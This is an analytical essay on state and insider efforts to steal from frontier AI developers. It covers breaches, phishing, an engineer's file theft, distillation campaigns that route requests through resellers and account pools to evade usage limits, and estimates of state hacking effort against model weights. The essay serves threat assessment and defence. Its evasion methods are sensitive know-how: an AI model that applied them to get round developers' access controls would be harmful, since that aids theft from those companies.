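Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), which carries a New York Times article, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives told employees and the board in April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI. They thought the culprit was a private person, and they knew of nothing linking that person to another country's government.

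If they were right, no state effort went into this theft. They may well have been, but without an FBI investigation there is little evidence to test their belief. The incident does show that one person could steal technical details from a leading developer, and that the public might not hear about it for 15 months.

The clearest public case of suspected state hackers targeting a frontier developer is a phishing campaign against OpenAI. In May 2024, a source OpenAI considered credible warned the company that a group called SweetSpecter was emailing its staff. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) says the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached an archive named "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a list of error messages while malware took control of the computer.

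SweetSpecter, which OpenAI calls a suspected China-based adversary, emailed OpenAI employees at their corporate and personal addresses. OpenAI found that its security systems had stopped the corporate emails before they reached inboxes, but it is less clear about what happened to those sent to personal addresses. It does not identify the group's employer.

The attempt probably took very little work. If two people spent a week on it, they used 10 working days, or less than 0.05 operator-years. The group also worked on other targets. Those previously reported were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure whose users asked about a car manufacturer's systems and about subjects that would interest government employees. OpenAI could see this other work because the hackers used its product, much as Sophos could watch exploit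 developers who tested their attacks on its firewalls.

Figures for the technology sector look more alarming, but they cover far more than AI. The sector includes hardware, chips, software, and IT services and consulting, according to TechInformed (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026 to hackers linked to China. It names five Chinese groups that targeted the sector more than any other industry, including Warp Panda, which repeatedly targeted North American technology companies and kept its access. CrowdStrike's public summary does not name any AI developer as a victim.

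CrowdStrike is also more cautious in its blog post than in its press release. In the post it calls AI capabilities "likely a high-value target", but in the headline of the press release, CrowdStrike (2026), it claims that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The post describes a group that tried common passwords against more than 340 organisations, most of them American, which does not mean that the group got in. The press release describes a campaign that "impacted" more than 340.

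In an earlier quarterly report, Google, which owns Mandiant, wrote that it had not observed direct attacks by APT groups on frontier models or generative AI products. But in September 2026 it reported that state-backed groups and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models that spring, at AI labs and elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). Google's Chinese example, however, is UNC6508, a group that attacked North American research institutions. CP24's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) seems to describe the same campaign. AI research was one of several targets in that campaign, along with defence intelligence, unmanned vehicles and medical research.

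### An engineer at Google

An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to his personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described the chips, networking and software in the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. None of the published descriptions of the files mentions model weights.

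Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at the trial, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a 2025 indictment that alleged more than 1,000. Even 1,000 files would average about three a day, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work by volume alone.

Prosecutors said that a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and that he founded his own company in 2023. In one document, his company promised to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting it, an intern allegedly used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office.

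In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding, for most of the time he was taking the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

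In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require the proof that a criminal conviction does, so they add little evidence that a state directed the theft. Ding seems to have looked for investors himself, whereas in the jet-engine campaign intelligence officers worked with the insiders. His case therefore does not add to the count of state teams, but it shows that a company in China could obtain a developer's secrets without hacking.

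### Distillation by rival companies

In distillation, a company trains a model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. Many AI companies do this legitimately, including with their own models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models, in breach of the developers' terms.

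The companies allegedly buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They also spread requests over pools of premium accounts to stay below usage limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If a developer blocks one route, software switches to another.

The largest published figures come from Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the company linked Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. The exchanges peaked at nearly three million a day and came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. If all those accounts were active on the busiest day, each averaged about 860 exchanges, or one every 100 seconds around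 the clock. Software must have sent nearly all the prompts, so a few engineers could have run the whole campaign.

These are accusations by a competitor and its government, and some of the agencies' details are unreliable. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, so at least one of the dates or models must be wrong. This makes the finer details harder to trust, but it doesn't undermine the main claim, which several developers' records could support.

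The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not say that state hackers took part, and a government can know what a company is doing without having ordered it. It would therefore be a mistake to count the six companies, or the seven Chinese labs in Anthropic's own report, as state teams attacking American developers.

### Whether several state teams have been inside one developer

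As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of several state hacking teams inside one AI developer at the same time. Microsoft may come closest, if it counts as an AI developer. The SolarWinds hackers looked at some of its source code, and its president testified in June 2024 about Chinese hackers who had used its systems to attack federal networks. But the two groups worked for different states, and the attack on federal networks targeted Microsoft's customers, not its AI.

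The lack of reports is weak evidence that this has not happened. The theft at NXP became public more than three years after the hackers had gone. With a similar delay, an intrusion that ended in 2026 would become public around 2030. Developers also have little reason to volunteer such news, as OpenAI's silence in 2023 suggests. Still, it is not an established fact that multiple state teams have been inside AI developers.

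### Why a state might concentrate

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, so a state that wants to steal the best ones has few targets, and even a modest hacking programme could assign several teams to each. The jet-engine hackers, by contrast, broke into 13 companies, partly because the parts and know-how for an engine are spread over many suppliers.

The models are also valuable to intelligence services. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He called such capabilities a serious risk to China's infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used either model against it. A ministry that sees a foreign model as a threat has a reason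 to find out what the model can do. His remarks show interest, but not that he assigned anyone to hack the two companies.

Lower-level activity is further evidence of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that a group aligned with China has been phishing AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. The group evidently wants to know where American AI is going. The specialists may also have been easier targets than the developers.

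Stealing quickly matters more than it did at Boeing, because AI models become outdated much faster than aircraft. The models that Moonshot AI allegedly copied from mid-2025 onwards range from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Fable 5, several generations later. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's value to a thief halves every six months. Stealing it after six months would then be worth twice as much as stealing it after a year, so a state might add people to get it sooner. The state would also have a reason to keep those people targeting the same developer, since the next model would be worth stealing too.

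Rival provincial offices may each go after the same company without a decision at the top. Chinese AI companies could also create demand for stolen technology, as state-owned aircraft makers may have done with jet engines. Their distillation of American models shows that they want those models' capabilities, but there is no public evidence that any of them has asked a state service to steal them.

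### Why a state might hold back

Each extra team makes discovery more likely, and the discovery of one team can end the others' access, as perhaps happened to the first Russian group at the Democratic National Committee. Among AI developers, the loss of access could spread further, because there are so few of them and one that finds an intruder can warn the rest. A state would also have to consider the political response. The United States sanctioned five entities over one engineer's theft, and would probably react more strongly to a state operation that stole a leading model.

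Good zero-days are scarce too, and a team that uses one against an alert company may lose it for every other operation. But Martin recounts a report from Anthropic that a Chinese-speaking group, including two operators it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. If students can do this, the scarcity of zero-days may stop being the main limit on how many companies an intelligence service can attack.

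There are also cheaper ways to get much of what a state wants:

- Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, so even the most capable models are not out of reach.
- Open models are free to download. Chinese services can already run capable domestic ones without a foreign developer's restrictions, which may be good enough for many purposes.
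- Hiring can be legal. An engineer who changes jobs takes general knowledge along, even without taking files. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from barring people because of their nationality, and its head of security told the Times that this brings some risk.
- Suppliers may hold the same secrets behind weaker defences.

None of these is a complete substitute for the weights. A distilled model learns from another model's answers and may still be worse at difficult tasks. Developers can also make distillation less useful by varying their models' answers, shortening the reasoning they show, or quietly sending suspicious customers to a weaker model, as the American agencies recommend. If that works, hacking will become more attractive. The huge distillation campaigns show strong demand for American models, but they may also have spared developers some hacking so far.

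The final reason to hold back is that a second copy of the same weights is worth almost nothing. Extra teams mainly raise the chance that at least one succeeds, unless they are after different things, such as training methods or customers' data.

These arguments are stronger against crowding dozens of operators into one network than against making a developer a priority. A cautious service could have one team inside the network, another watching suppliers, and most of its people looking for security flaws or potential recruits.

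### Illustration 1: moving a small share of operators

Suppose a state service has 1,000 operators skilled enough to work against a well-defended company. This number is an assumption. Mandiant thought that APT1 alone had between dozens and hundreds of operators, so a large state could plausibly have 1,000 in total, but not all of them would be good enough. If the service moves 5% of them onto four AI developers:

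1,000 × 5% ÷ 4 = 12.5, or 12 or 13 operators on each company

If it moves 20%:

1,000 × 20% ÷ 4 = 50 operators on each company

| Suitable operators | 5% moved: operators on each company | 20% moved: operators on each company |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 or 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 12 or 13 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 62 or 63 | 250 |

If the service assigned 5% of its operators to AI developers, each company would draw about 12.5 operator-years a year. That is close to the 15 estimated for a favoured victim of APT1, the highest figure for one company in the public cases. At 20%, each company would draw 50, more than the 33 that correspond to RAND's OC4. With two support staff for every operator, about 150 people would then be targeting each developer.

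So a state could exceed anything on public record by treating AI developers as somewhat more important than its other targets, without reorganising its intelligence services. The even split is also only a simplifying assumption. If one company had a clear lead, a service might assign all 50 operators in the 5% case to it.

The calculation is a better measure of labour than of danger. Fifty operators cannot all work in one network without getting in each other's way or attracting attention, and they might achieve more as exploit developers. But a headcount may understate what a future team can do, because AI tools automate parts of an intrusion.

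### Illustration 2: what extra teams add

Suppose four teams each have a 10% chance per year of stealing a developer's weights. If every team's result is independent of the others', and each year's result is independent of the last, the chance that at least one team succeeds within three years is:

1 − 0.9^(4 × 3) = 1 − 0.9^12 = about 72%

If all four succeed or fail together in any given year, they are no better than one team:

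1 − 0.9^3 = about 27%

The 10% is invented, but the gap between the results shows why the number of teams is of little use unless we also know what they share. Four teams that buy the same exploit from the same supplier will all fail if the developer has fixed the flaw it relies on. They may also all lose access when responders find one of them and reset every password. Teams are closer to independent if one recruits an employee, another attacks a data centre, and the others use different flaws.

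The truth probably lies between the two. If the four teams form two pairs that each share tools, the chance is about 47%, the same as for two independent teams.

Each added team contributes less, even when the teams are independent. The first team gives a 27% chance of success over three years, the second raises it to 47%, the third to 61% and the fourth to 72%. The fourth team takes as many people as the first but adds less than half as much. Crowding reduces the return further. If the four teams interfere with each other enough that each one's chance drops to 5% a year, their combined chance over three years is about 46%, slightly less than that of two undisturbed teams.

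Time may also help the attackers less than the calculation suggests. The 10% might mean that each year brings a fresh chance of a useful flaw or a careless employee, or it might reflect doubt about whether the company's defences can keep such teams out. If those defences never change and the same weakness decides every attempt, four teams trying for three years still have a 10% chance between them of getting in.

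### How far the earlier cases carry over

AI developers resemble the chip, telecom and aerospace companies in the earlier cases. Their staff keep valuable designs on ordinary office systems, as NXP's did, so a few stolen passwords could expose a lot. They also hold source code and private documents that customers put into chatbots, which a state might want for much the same reason it wants a telecom operator's call records. And China's government wants Chinese companies to be able to make what AI developers make, as it did with jet engines.

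The earlier estimates are probably a fair guide for documents and research discussions. One hacker copied such discussions from OpenAI in 2023, and a state team should need at most a few operator-years to do the same at a similarly defended company.

The earlier cases are a worse guide to the theft of weights, which are much more compact than anything stolen in those cases. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it as soon as they had suitable software and enough chips, whereas building a C-17 from stolen files would still take factories, materials and years of flight tests. This makes a single theft more valuable, and could justify more effort than any public case shows. A company can also guard one set of files much more closely than the hundreds of thousands the C-17 hackers claimed to have taken, so stealing it may require more people or better tools.

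Much of the effort might also fall on the cloud companies whose data centres developers often use to train and run their models. A state could attack the host without leaving any trace in the developer's own logs, as hackers reached Ericsson through HPE. The large cloud companies also serve governments and thousands of other businesses, so a state may already have people trying to break into them for other reasons. The extra labour needed to reach an AI developer could then be small, and the developer would have no way to measure it.

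Developers' security teams are younger than those of most aerospace companies, which have dealt with foreign spies for decades. After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep out foreign governments. OpenAI disputes his description of its security and says it dealt with the breach before he joined. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that developers would need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government, according to Gupta. The recent ratings at or just below SL3 also suggest weak defences, though Anthropic says RAND made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

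Weak security reduces the effort a state has to make. If four good operators can get in, there is little reason to send 50. The largest efforts might therefore come after developers have improved their defences and small teams start to fail, if the state still wants the models and cannot copy them closely enough by distillation.
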